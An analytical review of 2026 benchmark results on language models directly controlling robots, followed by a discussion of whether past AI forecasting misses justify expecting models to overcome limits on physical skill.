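The best systems also left the most delicate movements to a policy. Fang and colleagues later retrained their policy on the system's own successful attempts, so that it could take over earlier in each task. Calls to the language model fell by about 40%, and success stayed the same or rose slightly. These results are consistent with the view that words can't control skilled movement, because words no longer controlled the skilled part. But they do count against the further conclusion that a language model with tools can't get skilled work done.

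Whether engineering can remove the bottleneck for a new task then depends largely on whether someone can train the policy. Fang and colleagues got their 2.9 hours of RoboTwin demonstrations easily because the benchmark came with a program that could already perform the movements. On a real robot, they recorded 20 demonstrations by remote control for each of two kinds of fruit, and they describe one run in which the robot put both into a bowl.

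## Direct control by successive models: what improved and what did not

Under direct control, the language model commands the robot without a learned policy in between. If two models use the same interface and one does better, the difference has to come from the model. Direct control is therefore a good way to test for a ceiling, because near a ceiling more capable models should stop outperforming weaker ones.

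Until recently there was little to compare beyond GPT-4's hand trajectories. In 2025 Andon Labs put several language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner for Butter-Bench, a set of household errands. The best model completed 40% of them, compared with 95% for people, even though the robot had no hand to control. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that models still mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, although newer models were clearly stronger.

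### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks

The September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison. They ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra through all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Both models received the same camera images and used the same `move_eef` call. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88% success and Astra averaged 22.48%. DeepSeek-Flash, with ten attempts at each task, averaged 1.92%.

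RoboDojo's public leaderboard listed 40 learned policies at the time. The best of them, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%, so a general-purpose model had beaten every listed system built for robots. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the language models' prompts described each task and how RoboDojo scores it, and the policies never had this text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

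A 25-fold jump in success can come from better reliability at single steps as well as from a new ability. When asked only to pick up a named object, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20% of attempts and Astra in 84%, about four times as often. Suppose a longer task takes four steps of this difficulty and allows no second tries. GPT-5.5 would finish it 0.2^4 = 0.16% of the time and Astra 0.84^4 = 50% of the time, or about 300 times as often. Success on whole tasks stays near zero while the steps are unreliable and then climbs fast, which matters when extrapolating from these results.

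Astra's average combines very different results:

| RoboDojo task group | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and randomised scenes | 0% | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 2.8% | 31.0% | 4.4% |
| Memory | 1.7% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 0% | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 0% | 4.0% | 20.4% |

Astra did best on tasks that are hard to understand but don't require very precise movement. It pushed the T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while the best publicly available policy managed 0.7%. It succeeded in 50% of attempts at a block-aligning task and 40% at one that involves solving an equation. No publicly available policy completed either task.

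The policies did better than Astra when the movement itself was the hard part. One policy inserted the tubes in 59% of attempts, while Astra never did. Another built a tower in 79% of attempts, against Astra's 2%. In one recorded failure, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, Astra picked the correct tile, the one that matched its opponent's play, but completed none of its 50 attempts. The best policy completed 90%.

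A policy can insert the tubes in the same simulator, so the robot is capable of the task. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiment whether Astra lacks the skill or its images and commands are inadequate.

They also tried giving Astra an example of each task, recorded with the objects in different positions. On 340 matched attempts, success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example was given as images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was described in prose. The researchers suggest that an example adds little if the model already understands the task, and that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene.

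Astra was better at learning from its own mistakes within an attempt. The researchers took eight pick-up scenes that it normally solved and altered either the camera images or the hand's movements. It still solved all eight with the images upside down and six with them mirrored. It solved three when the software moved the hand about 10 cm off target in a random direction after every command. With one attempt per scene, these numbers are rough.

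The researchers had to stop their tests on physical robots because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, one, a bowl-stacking task, was a complete success. They don't treat this as a measurement of Astra's ability, since the trials are only a selection from an unfinished test.

### Nine models on a real robot

A month later, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, managed to test a range of models on real hardware. Most of the team works at Robocurve, which tests language models on robots. Their software limited how far an arm could move in one action, to prevent damage and injuries.

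The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some at several reasoning settings or speeds. Each model controlled a two-armed robot on six tasks: stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model made 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The score gives credit for partial progress. For example, putting one of three objects in the safe earns 25%, and putting in all three and closing the lid earns 100%. GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own.

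Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best mean score, 48.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was 0.13 points behind, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5% at high reasoning and normal speed. Complete successes were fairly rare, so a score of 48% mostly means that a model usually got about halfway.

Gemini 4 Argon, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol usually made good progress, and the other four models did much worse. Each of the top five stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, while none of the other four did so in more than 25%.

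Better aim accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps and GPT-6 Sol in 59%, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time, but it took an average of 6.7 actions to line up each grasp, which quickly uses up a limit of 40 actions.

The stronger models were also better at checking what their actions had done and correcting for errors, neither of which required finer commands or a faster connection. The bowls were too wide to grip whole, so the robot had to pinch the rim, which was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models lifted the bowl a little to check, while the weaker ones often trusted the reading, let go of a bowl they were holding and tried again. Real arms also sag slightly under their own weight, and the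 stronger models noticed and corrected for this more often.

Performance hardly improved on one task, standing the bottles up. In 180 attempts, the nine models stood one bottle up six times and never stood up a second. The bottles were so far away that the arm was almost fully stretched when it reached them, and the software limited how far the hand could tilt. Leet and colleagues blame their set-up for much of the failure, but they also fault the models for not finding a way around it, such as first moving the bottles closer.

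Robocurve later ran a bottle task with new controls that let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts with the new controls and in five of ten with the old ones. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Results with the old controls were far better than in the October study, so the two set-ups must have differed in other ways. Still, when nine models score almost nothing on a task, one of them can turn out to be capable of it with different controls.

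### A doubling time with about two months left

Leet and colleagues also estimated how fast the scores were rising. They took the models that set a new record at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their scores against release date. On that line, the score doubles every 53.9 days.

Redrawing the attempts at random 20,000 times and refitting the line each time gave doubling times whose middle 95% ran from 36.1 to 59.5 days. Most of that spread comes from whether Gemini 4 Argon beat Opus 5.5 and so counted as a record. It did in 45% of the redraws, and the doubling time was then near 53 days. In the rest, it was near 42 days. The interval covers chance variation between attempts but not the choice of tasks, which could matter more.

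A score that can't exceed 100% can't keep doubling. From 48.4%, the trend reaches 100% after

53.9 × log2(100 / 48.4) ≈ 56 days

and the ends of the interval give 38 and 62 days. So within about two months of the latest record, the curve has to flatten, even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

Odds are a better measure for this, because they have no upper limit. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. If the odds doubled every period instead of the score, 48.4% would become 65%, then 79%, then 88%. At low scores the two rules are hard to tell apart, since doubling a score of 10% gives 20% and doubling its odds gives 18%. A few record scores over four months aren't enough to tell which rule the models follow, let alone whether their scores will level off at 60% or at 95%.

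If scores on the bottle task stayed at zero, the mean would be only 83%, even with scores of 100% on the other five tasks.

It isn't clear that the improvement was steady. GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September and scored 42.5%. Opus 5.5 had reached 48.3% by 22 September, and Argon then scored almost no higher. The scores fit one big jump between the summer's models and September's at least as well as they fit a smooth curve. If there was one big jump, a trend line through the scores wouldn't be much use for predicting the next one.

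Speed and cost also improved. The highest rate rose from 12.4 completed subtasks an hour in July to 54.4 in September. Part of that increase came from paying for a premium ultrafast version of Astra, which set the record at $4.51 per subtask. At normal speed, Astra completed 31.5 an hour, still two and a half times the July record. The lowest cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 over about the same period, with a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon, which had the best score, was the slowest at 7.1 subtasks an hour. While reasoning, it sometimes left an arm stretched out for so long that the arm overheated.

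### Models released since then

Direct control improved again between September and November on Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of the attempts and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, completed 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The success rate roughly doubled in two months, close to the pace that Leet and colleagues found on other tasks, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

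GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to succeed at two of the Ember-0 tasks, tying a knot in a rope and unfolding a T-shirt. Rope and cloth are the materials for which coordinates seemed least suitable. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts, but those failures did not mean the task was impossible through this kind of interface.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine models control of a simulated Unitree G1 for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The models steer the robot by writing and running code, while a separate controller keeps it balanced, so this isn't direct control of the whole body. But the conditions are the same for every model, which makes it possible to compare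 older and newer members of a family. The scores, as Laurente-Ticong lists them, are out of 100 and include partial credit:

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) |
| OpenAI's Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) |
| Anthropic's Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) |
| Google's Gemini 4 | 45.5 (Argon) | 46.2 (Neon) |

Three of the four families gained more than 20 points. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, with full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

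But none of the models put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it, a method that doesn't work for a sock.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are improving too. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models in simulation through the same interface. Qwen3.6 completed 0.8% of tasks on the VLA-Arena benchmark and 8.3% on RoboTwin. The later Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 33.7% and 48.0%, while GPT-6 Astra completed 70.6% and 82.5%. On a real robot, the newer Qwen model packed four objects into a box in all five attempts, as Astra did, but took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with Astra's 6.9.

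Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index and tracks the best system of any kind. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. Language models now hold the top two places. The index rates systems by their odds of beating π0, an older VLA. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but the stall didn't last. The leader's odds on them have since risen 21-fold, though this doesn't mean that it succeeds 21 times as often.

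### Why the same model scores 16% and 92%

GPT-6 Astra's published results vary so much that a reader could use them to support almost any view of it. These are its results without a learned policy:

| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*) | Official step limit, no demonstrations | 15.6% |
| RoboDojo (Zhang and colleagues) | Official step limit, up to 100 calls, no demonstrations | 22.5% |
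| RoboDojo (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*) | Demonstrations and ten times the steps | 81.9% |
| Ember-0, real robot (量子位) | 16 tasks, 30 attempts each | 19.6% |
| Six real tasks (Leet and colleagues) | At most 40 actions | 42.5%, with partial credit |
| Eight real task set-ups (*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*) | Depth camera, self-written programs, up to two hours | 64 of 70 attempts |

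The two lowest RoboDojo figures come from the same model but differ by seven points. The harnesses used different prompts and handled the conversation differently, and the studies may have run different numbers of attempts. This gap is a reason for caution about small differences elsewhere.

The jump to 81.9% came from giving the model much more help and time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers twelve benchmarks, and on most of them Astra could study demonstrations beforehand, as it did in the experiments with different connections. This preparation raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks from SIMPLE, a simulated humanoid benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that a demonstration made performance worse, but they put a single example in the prompt, whereas Astra studied a whole training set in advance and could turn it into code.

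The researchers then allowed ten times the official number of steps. RoboDojo success roughly tripled, and about three-quarters of the attempts that had run out of steps now succeeded. The precision group gained the most. On precise tasks, Astra could detect a miss and try again, so many of its failures there were due to the official step limit. More steps helped much less on a long navigation benchmark, where Astra lost track of its plan. That benchmark still had the lowest success rate of the twelve.

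The 81.9% result used ten times the official number of steps, so it doesn't refute a ceiling on RoboDojo under the official rules. It does mean that the official score can't be evidence of what the interface makes impossible. An attempt under the longer limit took more than three hours on average, with the simulation paused whenever the model was thinking.

A physical robot can't stand still like that, and usually nobody has recorded demonstrations for it. When the same team moved to real robots, it gave Astra no demonstrations and usually allowed it 60 minutes. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, 2 of 4 at folding cloth with one of the arms, 9 of 23 at finding things with a wheeled robot, and 0 of 11 at inserting a plug. If all the plug attempts were equally hard, a true success rate above about 24% would produce 11 straight failures less than 5%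 of the time, but the rate could still be above zero.

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* also used real robots without demonstrations of the robot's movements, but Astra succeeded in 64 of 70 attempts. The tasks weren't easy, and included assembling parts after watching a video of a person doing it (8 of 10), building towers, turning dice to a given number (10 of 10) and folding a towel. However, the model had a depth camera on the robot's wrist, wrote its own programs to measure distances, and had up to two hours. Successful attempts took 11 to 51 minutes on average, depending on the task, and cost $7 to $24. Astra also successfully threw objects at a target in nine of ten attempts. A throw is fast, but a program can time the release because nothing unexpected happens during the throw.

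With that much help, the difference between models also looked smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, among the weaker models in the Robocurve test, assembled two pairs of parts in all five attempts, as Astra did. They took 14 and 22 minutes, and Astra took 9. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in three of five attempts. Of two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra succeeded once and Luna never did. So a newer model's advantage can be a higher success rate under a tight limit and a shorter time under a loose one.

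Insertion results differ in a similar way. Astra never inserted RoboDojo's tubes under the official limit and failed with every real plug, but it assembled the real parts most of the time. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra inserted a peg in 92% of attempts on RoboMME, a simulated benchmark where the robot has to remember something it saw earlier. Overall, it completed 737 of 800 attempts on the benchmark (92.1%), against 60.8% for the best learned policy on the leaderboard. People had scored 90.5%, but through a different interface.

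"Insertion" is evidently too broad a category. Inserting a loose peg in clear view mostly requires accurate aim. In the real assembly task, the model enlarged camera images to check whether a pin was lined up, lowered it gradually and looked again. When a tube kept falling over, the model picked it up at an angle of 15 degrees so that it could set it down upright. A plug fits tightly and needs a firm push, and in two of three attempts with one arm, the push caused a collision fault that stopped the robot. Success plausibly depends on how tight the fit is and whether the model can see it, but no study has yet varied the fit while holding everything else constant.

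### What still goes wrong

Giving a model more steps doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone. When a stronger model scored badly in the Robocurve test, it had usually made a mistake such as knocking an object off the table, bumping the safe shut or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. In the tests with ten times the steps, Astra tipped over a cup, stood it up again and carried on pouring, but the spilled liquid stayed on the table. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but each additional attempt is another chance to make one.

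Models also still misjudge whether they have finished. On RoboDojo, Astra concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image. It hadn't checked that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In another attempt, it put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off the stand. The stronger models' test lifts with the bowls show that this judgment can improve, at least where a simple check exists.

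The models are getting better at handling soft materials but are still unreliable. Astra folded a towel in all five attempts when it could make the folds one at a time, though each attempt took almost 51 minutes. When both arms had to fold the towel inwards at the same time, it succeeded in three of five. GPT-6.2 Astra's first success with a T-shirt suggests that handling cloth is possible, but in the humanoid test the laundry never got into the machine.

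Models are still weakest at controlling fingers and legs. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* found that Astra did best in its navigation comparisons. But Astra was worse than purpose-trained policies at moving an object around within a robot's hand, and its control of legged movement was still unreliable after repeated attempts. Both tasks need many small corrections in quick succession.

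The models also have trouble controlling force. In an additional experiment, Artificial Analysis gave the humanoid a breakable dish and told the models that it was fragile. Seven of the nine models still broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

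## The record of past scaling surprises and how much it proves

Nobody can test the models that will come after GPT-6.2 Astra, so people who expect much better robot control from them often argue from the history of earlier predictions. They point to scaling surprises, cases where a larger or newer model did what informed people had said this kind of model couldn't do, or couldn't do so soon. The argument is an induction:

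1. Informed people have often declared limits on what some kind of AI system can do.
2. Newer systems have passed most of these limits.
3. The claim that language models with tools can't match a person's physical skill is another limit of this kind.
4. Models will therefore probably pass it too.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania describes a long record of people forecasting that AI will never do something that it later does. Leet and colleagues apply the idea to robots, and think general-purpose models may one day do as well as systems made for robots. Their title refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods running on ever more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise.

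One can use this argument without knowing why the earlier predicted limits failed to hold. That makes it easy to apply, but it also means the conclusion depends entirely on which predictions one counts and how they turned out.

### The object on the table

Yann LeCun made the best-known of these predictions on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said he didn't think a machine could become intelligent purely from text. He gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it, which makes the object move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is".

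LeCun's prediction is unusually easy to check because he named a question and a training method and said "never". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It handled only text at first, and people who tried questions like LeCun's on it got correct answers. He was probably also wrong about what the text contains. Stories describe people bumping a table and spilling coffee, and physics exercises cover the friction between a moving surface and whatever rests on it. A model can combine such passages without having read the exact sentence.

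Correctly saying that an object on a table moves with the table doesn't show that a model could move the table without the object sliding, though. The object starts to slide if the table's acceleration exceeds μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between them and g is 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 m/s². Someone moving a table with a vase on it doesn't know μ and goes by sight and feel. LeCun still holds his broader view that text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the physical world, and that view doesn't depend on the table example. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he dismissed the plan of reaching superintelligence by training ever more language models as "just never going to work".

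*It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation, describes a similar case. A psychologist and a doctoral student asked GPT-3 whether a paper map or a stone is better for fanning coals, whether a warm thermos or a hairpin is better for smoothing a skirt, and whether a sandwich wrapper or a hamburger bun is better for covering one's hair. GPT-3 got all three wrong. The researchers argued that a model without a body can't work out what objects are good for unless it has read something similar. GPT-4 later got all three right. The researchers noted that GPT-4 was larger, had also been trained on images, and might have seen the questions before. They also found a new question that it got wrong. It said that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off.

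Their examples were overturned, but they kept their explanation and found another example to support it. The psychologist Gary Marcus has done the same. In 2019 he published a series of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and blamed the errors on its lack of a robust model of how events unfold. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3, along with similar new ones in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He found no sign of that, and bet that making models larger would fix such mistakes. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus still stands by his diagnosis "100%".

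A supporter of the induction would count all three claims as overturned, while the people who made them would count none. It seems fairest to count the example and the explanation separately. An explanation gradually loses support if its author keeps having to look harder for examples, but people can reasonably disagree about when it has failed.

### Forecasts with numbers

Numerical forecasts avoid most of this trouble, because people fix the question and the date in advance. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results:

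| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool a classifier) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. When Steinhardt's group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. The forecasters weren't careless. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

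The miss looked as large as it did partly by luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Progress was slower than predicted on the fourth benchmark, which measures robustness, or whether a system still works when someone tampers with its input. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen needs a kind of robustness at least as much as it needs the ability to solve competition problems.

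Five years later, forecasters were still mostly underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts covering 18 months, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already scored 53% at the end of 2025. Both of his forecasts had been higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open maths problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

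Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would fall part of the way back to the older trend. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone looking at a robot benchmark where the best model scores 4% could easily make the second mistake.

Some forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in a survey covering a single year, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. The most striking surprises he cites are in maths and programming, where a model can work without handling physical objects.

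### Household chores

The best physical case is a set of 15 household challenges for humanoid robots that the roboticist Benjie Holson posted in September 2025. They ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Holson said in an interview with Scientific American that he thought robots would manage some of the easiest within a month or two and the hardest within a year or a year and a half, though the resulting article, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, reports that he expected the challenges to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

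Holson's assumption about hardware matters more to the question of a ceiling than the speed does. Robots at the time had cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch, and he chose tasks that he thought would require better hardware. He expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensors. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. A wrist camera can capture the rubber on the fingers deforming, or the knife bending and the bread giving way, and the policy can estimate the force from those images.

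Holson predicted a limit for a given interface, and a robot exceeded that limit using the same interface. Of the cases here, this is the closest to what "ceiling" means for language models. It also shows that "a camera can't see forces" is too simple, since the pictures contained some information about forces.

But a language model with tools didn't do it. People steered the robots through each task hundreds of times, and the company trained a policy on the recordings. These policies start from networks trained on text and images, and Holson thinks this is why they don't have to learn from scratch what a teapot is. The robots' success is evidence for scaling up learned systems and for text as a useful starting point, but not that a model can do the job by sending commands in words. A policy can also watch the bread give way while the knife is pressing on it, whereas a model that gets its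 pictures after each movement sees only the result.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thinks they are at least six. He doesn't go lower because a robot that can roll up one sock may fail with a different sock, table or lamp, and each step towards a robot that works anywhere seems to take about ten times as much data.

### Predictions that came true late, or not at all

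Many confident predictions have also been too optimistic. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the researchers who named the field in 1956 told a funder that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months, in areas such as machines' use of language; that advance took decades.

Self-driving cars are the standard example in robotics. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with a small fleet in one city. Holson makes the same point with Waymo, which was driving on public roads in 2009 but couldn't sell him a ride until 2024. Those 15 years went into making the cars reliable, after the first ones had shown that driving was possible.

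In 2019, OpenAI's robotics team taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, although the hand finished only 20% of the hardest scrambles. By July 2021 the company had closed the team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who made the closure public, explained that OpenAI made great progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that robotics didn't have enough. OpenAI believed in scaling more than almost anyone, but it still judged that scaling wouldn't work for robots yet. It has since started a new robotics team, so it evidently didn't consider the problem permanent.

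In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. His mistake had nothing to do with AI lacking a body. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he had been too early for two reasons. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked talking to people and only interpreted scans. By Hinton's count there are now around a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans, but the profession hasn't disappeared.

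The cases suggest that people tend to be too pessimistic about what a model will score on a test and too optimistic about when a machine will do a whole job unsupervised. Much of this gap comes from reliability. A household robot that does 100 small things a day and succeeds at 99% of them has about one accident a day. At 99.9% it has one every ten days, which may still be too many if the accident could break a glass or hurt a child. Being "as good as a skilled person" includes being that reliable, so scores on MATH are a poor guide to when a robot will reach that level.

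### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People had expected the reverse, because adults find intelligence tests hard and walking easy. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

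Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it badly and notice the effort. LeCun makes much the same argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He argues that the abilities that separate people from other animals, such as language and logic, can't be very complicated because they appeared only in the last million years. Most of the complicated machinery already exists in cats and dogs. Chess feels hard, he says, because "Nature has not made us good at chess". A driver and a person getting out of a parked car find it easy to predict what the other will do, though he thinks this is in some ways much more complicated than chess.

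The paradox describes 2026 well. AI solved hundreds of open maths problems, but nine leading models couldn't get any laundry into a washing machine.

The evolutionary explanation is less secure because it assumes that what took evolution a long time will also take engineers a long time, which has not always been true. Eyes are ancient too, yet programs that recognise objects in photographs improved enormously in the 2010s, once researchers had large collections of labelled pictures and fast enough processors. Zaremba's account of why OpenAI closed its team suggests a simpler explanation, that computers did well at the things people had already written down or recorded. If evolution's head start is the reason, physical skill should stay hard for a long time, but if missing data is the reason, it should get easier as companies collect recordings. Holson's challenges are an early sign that it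 is getting easier. But the recordings are used to train policies, so they would mostly help language models that have a policy to call.

Either way, Moravec's paradox is a problem for premise 3 of the induction. Nearly all the limits that models passed, in competition maths, exams, programming and questions about hairpins, concern things people do with words and symbols. If physical skill is hard for machines for a reason that doesn't apply to exams, then even many surprises on exams are little evidence about physical skill.

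### Choosing what to compare with

Any induction of this kind has to choose a reference class, the set of earlier cases that the new one supposedly resembles. The answer changes a lot with the choice:

- Among claims that a language model would never answer some kind of question, nearly all the well-known examples have fallen.
- Among promises about self-driving cars, most dates passed without the promised car.
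- Among predictions about robots with learned policies, Holson's were too cautious, and OpenAI's decision to close its team looked reasonable for several years.
- Among claims about language models that command a robot directly, several have fallen since 2024, most clearly with the jump on RoboDojo in 2026.

The last class is the most relevant to the question, and it supports the induction. But it is by far the smallest and newest, and most of its cases come from a few months of 2026 and a handful of models. If a single improvement, such as better spatial reasoning in the September models, overcame ten limits, those ten cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

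LeCun also generalises from the past, but from a longer history. He says researchers in handwriting recognition, speech, vision and translation began by engineering everything by hand, then added a little machine learning, and finally trained one network to do the whole job. In the mid-2000s, hand-built methods still beat his own type of network at recognising objects because datasets were small and computers were slow. This history is close to Sutton's lesson, and it led LeCun to expect that learning will beat hand-engineering. But it doesn't favour language models, because a VLA that turns camera images straight into movements fits the pattern better than a language model that passes written coordinates to hand-written geometry software.

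### The claims people forget

Suppose someone can think of ten confident claims about what AI can't do, and models have since overturned eight of them. The obvious estimate is that the next such claim has an 80% chance of falling. (With only ten cases, the statistical uncertainty alone runs from about 44% to 97%, even if the cases are independent.)

But people are more likely to remember overturned claims. LeCun's line about GPT-5000 gets repeated because it failed. In the same interview he said that machines were nowhere near reproducing what a cat does with about 800 million neurons, and far fewer people quote that, perhaps because no system has refuted it. If standing claims are half as likely to be remembered as overturned ones, the two standing claims that came to mind represent four. The share overturned then falls from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 12, or 67%.

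In general, if someone remembers k overturned claims and s standing ones, and a standing claim is r times as likely to be remembered as an overturned one, the true share overturned is about

k / (k + s/r)

For the eight and two in the example, this gives:

| r | Standing claims, including forgotten ones | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 67% |
| 1/4 | 8 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 20 | 29% |

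Nobody has measured r. These counts are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on r, which people who use the argument rarely mention.

Another bias works in the opposite direction from memory, since some claims still stand only because they are new. If two of the four standing claims date from last month, there has been too little time to test them fairly, and leaving them out brings the share that failed back to 8 out of 10.

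The best remedy is to write the list down first. Steinhardt's contest did this with four benchmarks. Progress was faster than predicted on three and slower on one, which supports the induction but is much less impressive than the MATH result on its own. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten qualitative predictions made in January 2026. By the summer, AI seemed to have done one of the things it supposedly wouldn't do that year, getting a paper into a top maths journal, though this was less clear on closer inspection. Lists like these are short and mostly about software. A list of 50 physical tasks that language models supposedly can't do, written today and checked every six months, would be better evidence than remembered anecdotes.

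### "Not soon" and "never"

Most of the famous misses were about timing, and none of the three forecasts below included a ceiling. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected models to pass 50% on MATH, but only by 2025. Todd expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. The researchers in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve a great open problem, though not until about 2054.

To say there is a ceiling is to say that models will never pass a certain level, at least while the interface stays the same. Wrong predictions about when models will improve don't refute that claim. If a score can't exceed 60%, models may still reach 60% much sooner than anyone expected, and until then the rise looks the same as if the score were going to reach 100%.

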